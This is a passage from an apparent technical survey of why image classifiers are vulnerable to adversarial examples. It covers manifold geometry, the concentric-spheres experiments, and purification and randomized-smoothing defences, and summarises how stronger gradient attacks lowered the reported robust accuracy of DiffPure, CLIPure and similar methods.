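with probability at least 1 − exp(−(d − k)/16). Melamed and colleagues found that 98 principal components account for 90 per cent of the variance of CIFAR-10. For k = 98, d = 3,072 and half the units active, the slope is at least 0.49 and typically about 0.7. If every coordinate is about 1 in size, an input has length 55. A score of 1 would then fall to zero over a distance of about 1.4, under 3 per cent of that length, if the slope stayed the same along the way.

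### From a steep slope to an adversarial example

The slope may not stay the same, because units switch on and off as the input moves. To prove that adversarial examples exist, Melamed and colleagues use one direction for all data points. They add up the leftover weight vectors of the units that favour the other class and subtract those of the rest. They prove that if

d − k ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d),

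then, with high probability, a perturbation along this direction changes the label, and its length is at most

8√2 × |score| × (m/A′) × √(d/(d − k)),

where A′ is the number of active units that favour the other class.

The proof requires the codimension, d − k, to be well above m because random vectors overlap slightly. As the input moves, a unit's own leftover vector changes the unit's input by an amount proportional to (d − k)/d, while chance overlaps with the other vectors contribute about √(m(d − k))/d. The unit's own contribution is guaranteed to be larger only under this condition.

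For d = 3,072 and k = 98, the condition allows at most 8 hidden units. A network with 1,000 units would need inputs with about 880,000 coordinates. Even with 8 units, two of them active and favouring the other class, the guaranteed perturbation for a score of 1 may be as long as 46, nearly the length of the input. The theorem is therefore asymptotic and gives no useful guarantee for networks of practical width on images of this size. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof. Their result about the slope holds for any width.

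Their argument that scores stay small is also asymptotic. The logistic loss they use is almost flat at high scores, so training effectively stops once the lowest score is of order log² d. In very high dimensions, log² d is far below √d, but at d = 3,072 it is about 64, while √d is about 55.

### Smaller starting weights and weight penalties

If the leftover weights cause the problem, shrinking them should help. With starting weights of standard deviation β, the off-manifold slope is at most β√(2A(d − k)/m) with high probability. Setting β to 1/(d√2) lowers this bound to at most 1/√d, so cancelling a score of 1 would take a move of about √d, which is as long as the input itself.

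The other remedy is ℓ2 regularization, which adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. With step size η, each training step multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, and the data does not counteract this shrinkage. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, values from one of the paper's small experiments, reaching the same bound on the slope at d = 3,072 would take about 44,000 steps.

Melamed and colleagues first tested both remedies on seven points along a line in the plane, this time training every layer. After ordinary training, the boundary passed close to the points on either side of the line. Dividing the starting weights by three or adding the penalty moved the boundary much farther away. A five-layer network behaved similarly.

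They then trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784-dimensional space, and on MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. When the first layer started with smaller weights, unrestricted and off-manifold attacks needed longer perturbations, while on-manifold attacks needed perturbations of about the same length. Initial weights left over after training explain this pattern well, but errors on the manifold would not.

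Photographs do not lie exactly in a subspace. The other 10 per cent of CIFAR-10's variance is spread over the remaining 2,974 directions, so training does change the weights there, though probably slowly. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) allows for this by defining on-manifold and off-manifold directions by how much the data vary along them. It connects adversarial vulnerability to ill-conditioning, which makes gradient descent much slower in some directions than in others.

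### Clusters with different offsets

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that the effect of leftover weights should vanish with enough training. Once a network fits its training data, further training keeps increasing the weights along the data subspace, while the leftover weights stay fixed and matter less and less. Haldar et al. attribute the effect to finite training and large starting weights, and accept that real training is always finite.

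They propose a cause that survives unlimited training. Their data form q clusters, each close to a flat k-dimensional piece, and every cluster has its own small random offset in all d coordinates, with variance τ² per coordinate. The offsets are weak but genuine clues to the label, so the trained network uses them, and an attacker can imitate them. For two-layer networks, they prove that new points from the clusters get the right label with high probability, yet some off-manifold perturbation changes it. If τ² is of order k/d, about the largest their conditions permit, the ℓ2 length of this perturbation is at most of order

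(1/c) × √(k/q) × √(d/(d − k)),

where c is the smaller class's share of the clusters.

The last factor, the only one that depends on the ambient dimension, is 1.41 at d = 2k and 1.05 at d = 10k, and it never falls below 1. CIFAR-10's ambient dimension is more than 30 times the highest nearest-neighbour estimate of k, so adding coordinates would hardly change this ℓ2 bound. The perturbation's ℓ∞ size does tend to zero as d grows, roughly as √(log d / d), because the same ℓ2 length is spread over more coordinates. This theorem is asymptotic as well. With two clusters, its conditions require k to be above about 57,000 if the constant hidden in one of the conditions is 1.

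In simulations with k = 100 and 1,000 training points, the ℓ2 perturbation needed to cut accuracy to 10 per cent followed the predicted trend as d grew, and unrestricted attacks became more off-manifold. With d fixed at 2,000, raising k made the networks more robust. Smaller starting weights and weight penalties improved robustness only slightly, unlike in the experiments of Melamed and colleagues. The difference fits the theory, since weights that detect the offsets help fit the training data, so training tends to keep them.

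### Adding coordinates without adding information

Haldar and colleagues also added grey borders to MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide raises the ambient dimension from 784 to 1,156 and leaves the distances between images unchanged. As the border widened, the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool a convolutional network shrank and then levelled off. A classifier that ignores the border would be as robust as before, so the drop in robustness came from training.

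Their test with photographs is harder to interpret. They trained networks to tell dogs from churches in images 64, 128 and 320 pixels wide. The estimated intrinsic dimension stayed between 21 and 23, and all the networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy, but those trained on larger images were more vulnerable at the same ℓ∞ radius. However, a given ℓ∞ radius permits a perturbation with five times the ℓ2 length at 320 pixels as at 64. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues saw the same ℓ∞ trend across several architectures, but leave open whether it comes from the geometry of the data or the networks' architecture.

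Khoury and Hadfield-Menell varied the codimension by adding coordinates that were zero for every point. Their two classes were concentric circles of radius 1 and 3 in a plane, so ε was 1. They took 1,000 random training points from each circle, trained ordinary networks 20 times per setting, and attacked them with ℓ2 perturbations. The networks became steadily less robust as the codimension grew. Errors on the circles themselves probably didn't cause this, because the training points were so dense. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled nearly all the perturbed points correctly, in line with the sampling theorems, although the attacks had targeted the networks rather than this classifier.

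They also measured the share of adversarial perturbations that pointed within 10 degrees of a direction perpendicular to the circle. They take the high shares as evidence that adversarial perturbations align with these directions, but in high codimension almost every direction is that close to one. The last column gives the share for perturbations in random directions, calculated from the geometry.

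| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations | Random perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

Only the first two rows clearly show that attacks favour off-manifold directions. At codimension 500, the adversarial perturbations were slightly less perpendicular to the circle than random ones.

In another experiment, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used adversarial training on two parallel square patches, 20 units wide and 2 units apart. A threshold on one coordinate is again a small and perfectly robust classifier. They placed 450 training points so that every point of the patches lay within 1 unit of a training point, and trained at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Perturbations shorter than 1 still fooled the networks, and the length needed fell as the codimension grew. With 6,498 points the networks became more robust, mainly at low codimension,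 but remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier using the original 450.

This is direct evidence that training can fail even when a robust classifier exists, is small and needs few examples. The training radius may have exaggerated the failure, because it equals ε and so leaves no room for error in placing the boundary. Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training closes the gap between intrinsic and ambient dimension, because the altered inputs fill the whole tube. But on these patches, the altered training points did not protect the whole tube.

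### Errors on the manifold itself

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied two classes that lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Each sphere has dimension k = 499 and codimension 1, so each point has only one off-manifold direction. A classifier that checks whether an input's length exceeds 1.15 labels every point on both spheres correctly, and no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its prediction.

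"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points from two concentric spheres. The network made no errors on 20 million new points. The paper then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, returning each point to its own sphere after every step so that its true label could not change. This attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

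Concentration of measure explains how errors can be so rare and so close. Gilmer and colleagues show that if a classifier mislabels a share α of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about z/√d, where z is the value that a standard normal number exceeds with probability α. At d = 500, an error rate of 1 per cent limits the average distance to about 0.10. Doubling that limit requires an error rate below two in a million. They trained 60 networks, with three architectures and varying numbers of examples. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the limit. Rearranging the errors could therefore hardly have increased the distance, and the networks would have had to make fewer errors to increase it substantially.

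A simpler network shows where the errors come from. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is perfect exactly when every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. With a million training examples, 325 of the 500 coefficients fell outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10^−20. At a random point, coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker moves the point towards an axis whose coefficient is wrong. With 50 million examples, all 500 coefficients came out right.

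Gilmer and colleagues also started this network at a perfect solution and then trained it on the million examples. Attacks began to succeed after 1,000 steps. Training lowers the average loss, which can fall while the worst-case loss rises, so training can move a network away from a robust solution.

A network can also be too small to classify perfectly without this being visible in the test error. In 2,000 dimensions, a network of this kind with 1,000 hidden units has half the number needed for a perfect solution, but its estimated error rate was only 10^−21 on the inner sphere and 10^−9 on the outer one.

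*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows that a graph-based method can solve the spheres task robustly with a modest amount of data. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. Linking every pair of points closer than, say, 1.5 therefore joins the inner points into one tightly connected group and leaves the outer points isolated. The method classifies a new point by adding it to this graph, and makes almost no errors on either natural or adversarial examples. The task's difficulty therefore lies in how standard networks learn it.

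### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues made more realistic images that lie on a known manifold. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them, using a program that could compute how each pixel depends on these settings. They trained networks on 250 to 40,000 of these images.

They first attacked the networks with ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, then searched the manifold for the image nearest to each adversarial example. The nearest image was almost always the original, so the perturbations had left the manifold nearly at right angles. A random perturbation would do the same, since letters in a given font vary in only about six ways and the images have 784 pixels. The experiment still shows that these adversarial examples lay off the manifold.

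Stutz and colleagues next restricted the attacker to the shifts, shears and other changes that generate the data. These attacks also succeeded but were harder to find, and their success rate fell along with the test error as the number of training images grew. They conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization, the ability to label new images correctly. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed with the test error, except against adversarially trained networks. A success rate near its maximum could hide a trend, but on photographs of faces they reached the same conclusion from the average size of the perturbation.

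A low test error is much stronger evidence of on-manifold robustness when k is small. On a 6-dimensional sphere of radius 1, errors covering 1 per cent of the surface can be as far as 0.9 from an average point, compared with 0.10 on the 499-dimensional sphere. This difference can explain a result on the spheres that seems to contradict the link between on-manifold robustness and test error, where a network made no errors in 20 million tests but still had an on-manifold error near every point.

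Training on the hardest on-manifold variations of each letter made the networks more accurate, especially when there were few training images. The benefit shrank when a learned image generator was used to approximate the true manifold, and it disappeared for clothing images. Ordinary adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of standard training. That increase is small compared with the exponential factors in the worst-case theorems, but it applies to accuracy on unaltered images, not robust accuracy.

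### Boundaries that cling to the manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how a boundary might end up so close to the data. They trained a network on points of two classes scattered over a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. The boundary first moved close to the whole sheet, then formed shallow dimples that passed below the points of one class and above those of the other. An attacker can cross this boundary with a short vertical move, whereas a vertical wall between the classes would have been robust.

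They suggest that shallow dimples are easier to learn because, if the score changes steeply in the vertical direction, the boundary can switch sides between neighbouring points of different classes without bending sharply. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This result agrees with the model but cannot confirm the shape of the boundary, which nobody can inspect in 3,072 dimensions.

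The model also offers an explanation for a puzzling result from Ilyas and colleagues (2019). They altered images of each class until a trained network assigned them to another class, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new network still labelled many unaltered test images correctly. In the dimpled model, with two classes, the alterations push images of one class below the old boundary and images of the other above it. A new boundary that fits the altered images and their wrong labels ends up close to the old one. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the result to features that predict the label but that people do not notice. Shamir and colleagues consider the two explanations compatible.

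On this view, adversarial training keeps the dimpled decision boundary but deepens its dimples. An attacker then has to move farther off the manifold to cross the boundary, so on-manifold changes become relatively more useful. This would explain why adversarial perturbations of robust networks partly resemble the target class.

### Which explanation fits photographs

For photographs, researchers must approximate the manifold. Shamir and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to k numbers and reconstructs it from them. Varying each number slightly changes the reconstructed image in one direction, and they treated these k directions as on-manifold. They split successful ℓ2 perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts and measured how much the on-manifold part alone changed the classifier's scores. They also ran attacks restricted to the on-manifold directions.

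| Collection | k | k as a share of d | Share of the effect from the on-manifold part | Length of on-manifold attack, relative to unrestricted | √(d/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 2.0% | 8% | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 4.2% | 4% | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 2.4% | 2% | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacks restricted to off-manifold directions were only 1 to 3 per cent longer than unrestricted ones. If a network were equally steep in every direction, the on-manifold directions would account for k/d of the effect, and an on-manifold attack would be √(d/k) times as long as an unrestricted one. The figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are close to those values, and on MNIST the network was steeper along the manifold. Off-manifold attacks may therefore succeed mainly because there are so many off-manifold directions, whereas Shamir and colleagues take the results as evidence that networks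 develop especially steep slopes at right angles to the manifold. A robust network would have to be much flatter in the off-manifold directions than these networks were.

The approximation is rough. The average ℓ2 distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction was 7.9, while an adversarial perturbation was about 0.3 long. For ImageNet the figures were 38.8 and about 0.15. The on-manifold directions therefore came from a point much farther from the image than the decision boundary was. Some directions counted as off-manifold may also be fine detail that real photographs contain but the autoencoder discards. Conversely, a learned generator can produce images off the true manifold, as Stutz and colleagues observed with some misshapen letters.

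Other evidence depends less on the exact manifold. Gilmer and colleagues tested whether concentration of measure could explain the vulnerability of an ordinary MNIST network. The network mislabelled 0.7 per cent of test images, and the average distance from an image to an error was 1.3. They then constructed a set that contained 1 per cent of the images and was an average distance of 6.59 from an image. An error rate of this size therefore does not force errors to be nearby, so the on-manifold error rate is not enough to explain the MNIST network's vulnerability. CIFAR-10 networks also extend their labels far beyond the data. Salvatore and colleagues report that the region a network confidently assigns to one class has about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions.

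Adversarial training may change the balance. In the CIFAR-10 measurements of Fawzi and colleagues, it cut the ratio of on-manifold to unrestricted perturbation length from about 30 to about 4. Their manifold was also a learned generator, so the exact ratios are uncertain. If the trend is real, then as a network becomes more robust off the manifold, its remaining vulnerability depends more on ordinary generalization.

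## Defences that use the data manifold

If most adversarial perturbations of ordinary networks point off the manifold, a defence could remove the off-manifold part before classifying the image. By the argument of Fawzi and colleagues, a classifier that first moves each input to the nearest manifold point has a robust radius against arbitrary perturbations at least half its radius against perturbations that stay on the manifold. This holds in any ambient dimension, and the classifier needs no adversarial training. Nobody knows the manifold of photographs, so these defences approximate it with a learned image generator.

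### Projection with an image generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated.

In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) used the low-dimensional set of images that a GAN's generator G can produce as the manifold. For an input x, their defence searches for the latent vector z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and classifies G(z) instead of x. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points. They tested the defence on four MNIST classifiers against attackers who knew both the classifier and the defence in full. Accuracy stayed between 92 and 99 per cent, compared with 2 to 33 per cent without the defence. They warned that the method depends on how well the GAN is trained.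 They also expected the long search to hinder attackers, who must work out how each pixel affects its result, but this makes adversarial examples harder to find without necessarily making them rarer.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, searched for adversarial examples among the images the generator can produce. They always found one, at an average ℓ2 distance of about 2.1 from the original image, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier. A perfect projection would leave these images unchanged, so it would increase the perturbation an attacker needs by only about 45 per cent. The actual defence projects imperfectly and happened to undo this attack. A second attack, designed for the imperfect projection, cut accuracy to 55 per cent at ℓ2 distances of up to about 4.

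They also tested PixelDefend, which uses a different kind of generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. Its developers had reported 46 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255. The stronger attack reduced this to 9 per cent.

### Purification with a diffusion model

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which never searches for a nearest point. It first mixes the input with random noise,

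x_noisy = √α × x + √(1 − α) × ξ,

where ξ is a list of independent standard normal numbers and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise grows. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, each of which moves the image towards more likely images. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. But too much noise destroys the image's content, so as noise increases, ordinary accuracy falls steadily, while robust accuracy rises and then falls. In their main CIFAR-10 setting, α is about 0.9. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.17 per value and an ℓ2 length of about 9.4, over five times the 1.74 of the largest allowed attack. The noise is spread over 3,072 directions, though, and its component along the attack is typically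 only a tenth as long as the attack. Noise alone therefore cannot hide a perturbation of this length, and the denoising steps have to remove it.

On 512 CIFAR-10 test images, DiffPure had 89.0 per cent ordinary accuracy and 70.6 per cent robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Its robust accuracy was about five points higher than that of the best comparable adversarially trained network. DiffPure also withstood kinds of attack it had not been trained against, including small spatial distortions.

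### Accuracy under stronger attacks

A strong attack on DiffPure needs the gradient of the whole defence, including dozens of denoising steps, and computing it takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used a numerical method that avoids storing the steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, approximated the denoising with fewer, longer steps and computed the gradient through those directly, which lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.8 per cent. *ADBM* (2024) used the full gradient and reported 45.8 per cent.

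Randomness also makes the defence harder to evaluate. When Nie and colleagues made the denoising steps deterministic, ordinary accuracy rose slightly to 90.8 per cent, but robust accuracy was only 39.9 per cent. They took this as a sign that randomness protects the classifier. The randomness may instead have weakened the attack, which has to average over many random outcomes. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an evaluation that controlled the randomness and measured a robust accuracy of 16.8 per cent. This is a harsher test, because a real attacker might not be able to predict the random numbers.

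Newer purification methods have had the same problem. CLIPure purifies an image by optimisation, either in the representation space of CLIP, an image-and-text model, or with a diffusion model. *TARO* (2026) found that the original evaluation gave the attacker an incomplete gradient, and corrected it. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255. It includes GDMP and ADP, two earlier methods similar to DiffPure.

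| Defence | Weaker evaluation | Stronger evaluation | Source of the stronger figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% | Lee and Kim |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure | 70.6% | 46.8% | Lee and Kim |
| CLIPure, CLIP version | 91.1% | 0.0% | *TARO* |
| CLIPure, diffusion version | 88.0% | 0.0% | *TARO* |

The zeros show that an untested gradient deserves little trust, though *TARO* adds that they do not show that every defence of this kind must fail. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) provides a way to compute exact gradients through long random purification without storing every step.

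An attacker may also submit the same image repeatedly. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out that testing a randomised defence once per image understates this risk. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of producing a wrong label, ten attempts produce at least one error 65 per cent of the time. The same is true of an unaltered image with a 10 per cent chance of error, so a test that counts any failure also counts ordinary mistakes. An attack in *Keep It Real* (2025) left a diffusion defence with 14.1 per cent worst-case accuracy on 64 images that it had initially classified correctly. The sample is small because attacking even these 64 images took two large processors two days.

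### Why projection fails

A learned model of the manifold may be inaccurate. For example, the autoencoder of Shamir and colleagues moved CIFAR-10 images many times farther than an adversarial perturbation does. Such a model discards much real detail along with the perturbation. A more flexible model can instead preserve some of the perturbation. Samangouei and colleagues found that G(z) began to reproduce part of the adversarial noise if the search for z ran too long.

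The projection step may itself be sensitive to small changes. Fawzi and colleagues argue that the nearest manifold point moves by at most 2δ, but they assume that the original image lies exactly on the manifold. If the image is a distance e from the model's manifold, the limit becomes 2(δ + e), which is about 16 for the autoencoder's average distance of 7.9. The nearest point can then jump to a distant part of the manifold, unless the image stays well within the manifold's reach. In practice, projecting by gradient search adds further instability, because the search may settle on a different image after a slight change to its input.

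Diffusion purification may not project images onto the data manifold. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue that gradient-based attacks in effect target the diffusion model, causing it to produce adversarial images. They report that the defence collapses when the evaluation accounts for randomness and repeated submission. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes in their input and found that they rarely restore the original response and more often smooth or redirect the perturbation.

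Even an exact projection does not remove on-manifold perturbations. The adversarial examples that Athalye and colleagues found among the GAN's images lie on the generator's manifold. Some may lie off the true manifold of digits, and a better generator would exclude those. For any that lie on it, only a classifier that generalises better can remove the errors.

These failures show that the available generators do not provide an accurate and stable projection, and that a defence needs a guarantee as well as a good score against known attacks. Low intrinsic dimension may still make robustness possible.

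### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into one with a provable ℓ2 radius. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, applies f to each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p > 1/2 under the noise, no perturbation shorter than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal number stays below with probability p. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary with all the copies that get other labels on its far side. This boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the input, and the attacker must cross it to bring the label's share down to half.

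The guarantee holds for any f, so f can include a diffusion model that denoises each noisy copy before classification. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* and *DensePure* use this approach, called denoised smoothing. It has nearly the same components as DiffPure, but the proof does not require the diffusion model's gradient to be computable. Nor does it require the model to be accurate, although a better denoiser raises p.

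The certified radii are modest, however. With DiffPure's noise level of 0.17 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.40. A radius of 1.74 would cover every ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, but at the same p it would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.75. That is three quarters of the pixel range and would leave few pictures recognisable.

### Smoothing in a subspace

Randomized smoothing can add noise in only some of the d directions. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, proposed adding it only within a subspace found by PCA, and noted that CIFAR images lose little when projected onto 200 dimensions. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, worked out which perturbations such a classifier withstands. Their classifier projects an image onto the leading principal components,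 adds noise there, reconstructs an image from each noisy copy and takes a vote. If the vote has a certified radius R within the subspace, the label does not change under any perturbation whose projection onto the subspace has length at most R. The part of the perturbation outside the subspace can have any length, because the projection removes it.

On CIFAR-10, with 450 components, ordinary accuracy was 85.8 per cent, against 87.8 per cent for plain smoothing. The median volume of the certified region within the cube of possible images grew by a factor of about 10^1202. In 3,072 dimensions, stretching a region by a factor of only 2.5 in every direction increases its volume that much. The radii within the subspace were similar to those of plain smoothing, so an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget who stays in the subspace faces much the same limit under both methods. Such an attacker could, for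 example, brighten every pixel by 8 levels, which changes the image almost entirely along the leading components.

Pfrommer and colleagues also attacked an unprotected network using only directions outside the subspace that holds 99 per cent of the data's variance. These attacks needed about four times the ℓ∞ radius of unrestricted attacks to achieve similar success. Deleting those directions therefore removes a weakness but leaves the network exposed to stronger attacks. The subspace has 620 dimensions, far more than the nearest-neighbour estimates of k, partly because a flat space needs extra dimensions to contain a curved manifold.

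### A certificate for a union of linear subspaces

Besides their existence theorems, Pal, Sulam and Vidal constructed a classifier for data in which each class lies on its own low-dimensional linear subspace. It takes clean training images s₁, …, s_N and writes an input x as a combination of a few of them plus a small remainder, by minimising

|c₁| + … + |c_N| + (λ/2) × ‖x − (c₁s₁ + … + c_N s_N)‖²,

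where λ controls how heavily the remainder counts. An equivalent problem is to find the vector v closest to λx among all vectors with |sᵢ·v| ≤ 1 for every training image. These vectors form a polyhedron. The closest one lies on some face, and the images with |sᵢ·v| = 1 there are called active. The classifier returns the most common label among the active images. Every input whose closest point lies on the same face has the same active images and so the same label. These inputs form a polyhedron too, which is the certified region.

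Suppose class A lies on the horizontal axis of a plane and class B on the vertical axis, with one training point each, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and λ = 2. The allowed vectors fill the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. For the input (1, 0.2), λx is (2, 0.4), and the closest allowed vector is (1, 0.4). Only the class A point is active, so the label is A. The same holds for every input whose first coordinate is at least 1/2 and whose second is between −1/2 and 1/2. The nearest edge of this region is 0.3 from the input, but an attacker can increase the first coordinate by any amount without changing the label. If there were a third coordinate that was 0 in all the training data, changing it by any amount would not affect the label either, so the classifier is insensitive to such off-manifold directions without having to learn this from data.

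Linear structure can also greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Only k linearly independent images are needed to span a k-dimensional linear subspace, whereas covering a general k-dimensional manifold takes exponentially many in k. Ensuring that the active images come from the right class may take more than k examples, depending on how the examples are spread and on the angles between the subspaces.

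### The comparison on MNIST

Pal and colleagues' classifier used 10,000 MNIST training images, scaled to an ℓ2 length of 1, and was about 97 per cent accurate. They compared it with a smoothed convolutional network by attacking the network with perturbations confined to the regions where their own classifier's labels were certified not to change. The network's accuracy fell below 10 per cent at a perturbation length of about 0.4. The accuracy that smoothing could certify fell below 10 per cent at about 0.06.

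This shows that the polyhedra contain perturbations that defeat smoothing, but the comparison is uneven because the attacks were restricted to regions where one of the two classifiers has a guarantee. Pal and colleagues also found perturbations outside the polyhedra that fooled their classifier. They did not tune the smoothing, and they estimated p from only 100 noisy copies at 99.9 per cent confidence. Even if all 100 copies agree, the certified radius is at most 1.5σ, compared with 3.8σ for 100,000 copies.

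Finding the largest ℓ2 ball inside a polyhedron can take too much computation because it involves all the corners of a high-dimensional face, so Pal and colleagues also smoothed their own classifier to obtain an ℓ2 radius. Solving for the active images took about 12 seconds per input on one processor.

### The cost of assuming clean data and exact subspaces

The polyhedral guarantee is a fact about projection, so it remains valid when the data break the assumptions, but such data make the labels less accurate or the regions smaller. In the example with a third coordinate, suppose noise changes its value from 0 to 0.01 in the class A training point and to −0.01 in the class B point. The certificate then covers only values of that coordinate between about −30 and 70. That range is still wide, but thousands of training images with independent noise can together span every direction, and the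 classifier can then combine them to reproduce an attacker's perturbation. Pal and colleagues leave noisy training data to future work.

The assumption of linear subspaces is harder to meet because it implies that any weighted sum of two images of a class belongs to the same class, yet the average of two cat photographs looks like a double exposure. Handwritten digits fit the assumption well enough for the method to reach 97 per cent accuracy. For CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues applied the method to features computed by another network, where classes lie closer to subspaces. The certificate then covers limited changes to the features, and they leave open whether a small change to the pixels can move the features out of the certified region.

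## The dimension and accuracy of today's most robust networks

Purification with image generators has not held up against strong attacks, so the most robust image classifiers still come from adversarial training. The best of them correctly classify about 75 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images under the standard attacks. Researchers have tried to explain the remaining failures by measuring the regions of input space that networks assign to each class, and to reduce the failures by using more data and larger networks.

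### Sampling the region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs for which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9, whatever those inputs look like to a person. To sample it, they start from noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then raise the class's log-probability with steps like those of projected gradient descent, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, until the probability passes 0.9. They collect up to a million samples per class.

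They summarise the spread of the samples by the participation ratio. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along the principal components, it is

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

The participation ratio equals q when the variance is equal along q directions and zero along the rest. Variances of 4, 4 and 0 give 64/32 = 2, and variances of 4, 1 and 0 give 25/17, or about 1.5. Like a global PCA, the participation ratio measures how many linear directions a set spreads along, so it can exceed the intrinsic dimension k.

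For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8 per cent ordinary accuracy and no robust accuracy, the participation ratio of the network's regions was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. The TwoNN estimator gave a dimension of at least 500 for the network's regions and about 20 for natural images.

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, averaging about 250 for the most robust networks. In a network with 43 per cent robust accuracy, it ranged across classes from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and all the samples looked like noise. In a network with 71 per cent, it was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and some samples from these classes were recognisable as animals. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation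 matched those of natural images little better than chance.

The gap is larger for bigger images. In a standard ImageNet network, the regions had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for natural images of a class. More robust ImageNet networks again had lower values. For CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption, sampled images scoring at least 0.6 had a participation ratio above 135,000. A caption of random letters gave about the same value as "a photo of a bedroom". Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple caption, well below this threshold.

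### The ellipsoid model

Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension causes adversarial examples, because a region that spreads in nearly every direction passes close to every image. They illustrate this with a solid ellipsoid of dimension q, placed at random in the d-dimensional cube. The difference between two random points in the cube has variance 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 along each axis. A random point therefore misses the ellipsoid by an average squared distance of 1/6 in each of the d − q directions where the ellipsoid has no thickness. Along the other q directions, it misses only if it lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. The expected squared distance is approximately

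(d − q)/6 + [ max(0, √(q/6) − R) ]²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. With radii between 6 and 30 and d = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

These correspond to distances of about 22 and 7, whereas the longest allowed attack on a CIFAR-10 image has length 1.74. The model therefore reproduces the trend but places the region too far away for an attacker to reach. It also predicts little benefit from closing the remaining gap, since reducing q from 250 to 10 raises the distance only from 21.7 to 22.6, or 4 per cent.

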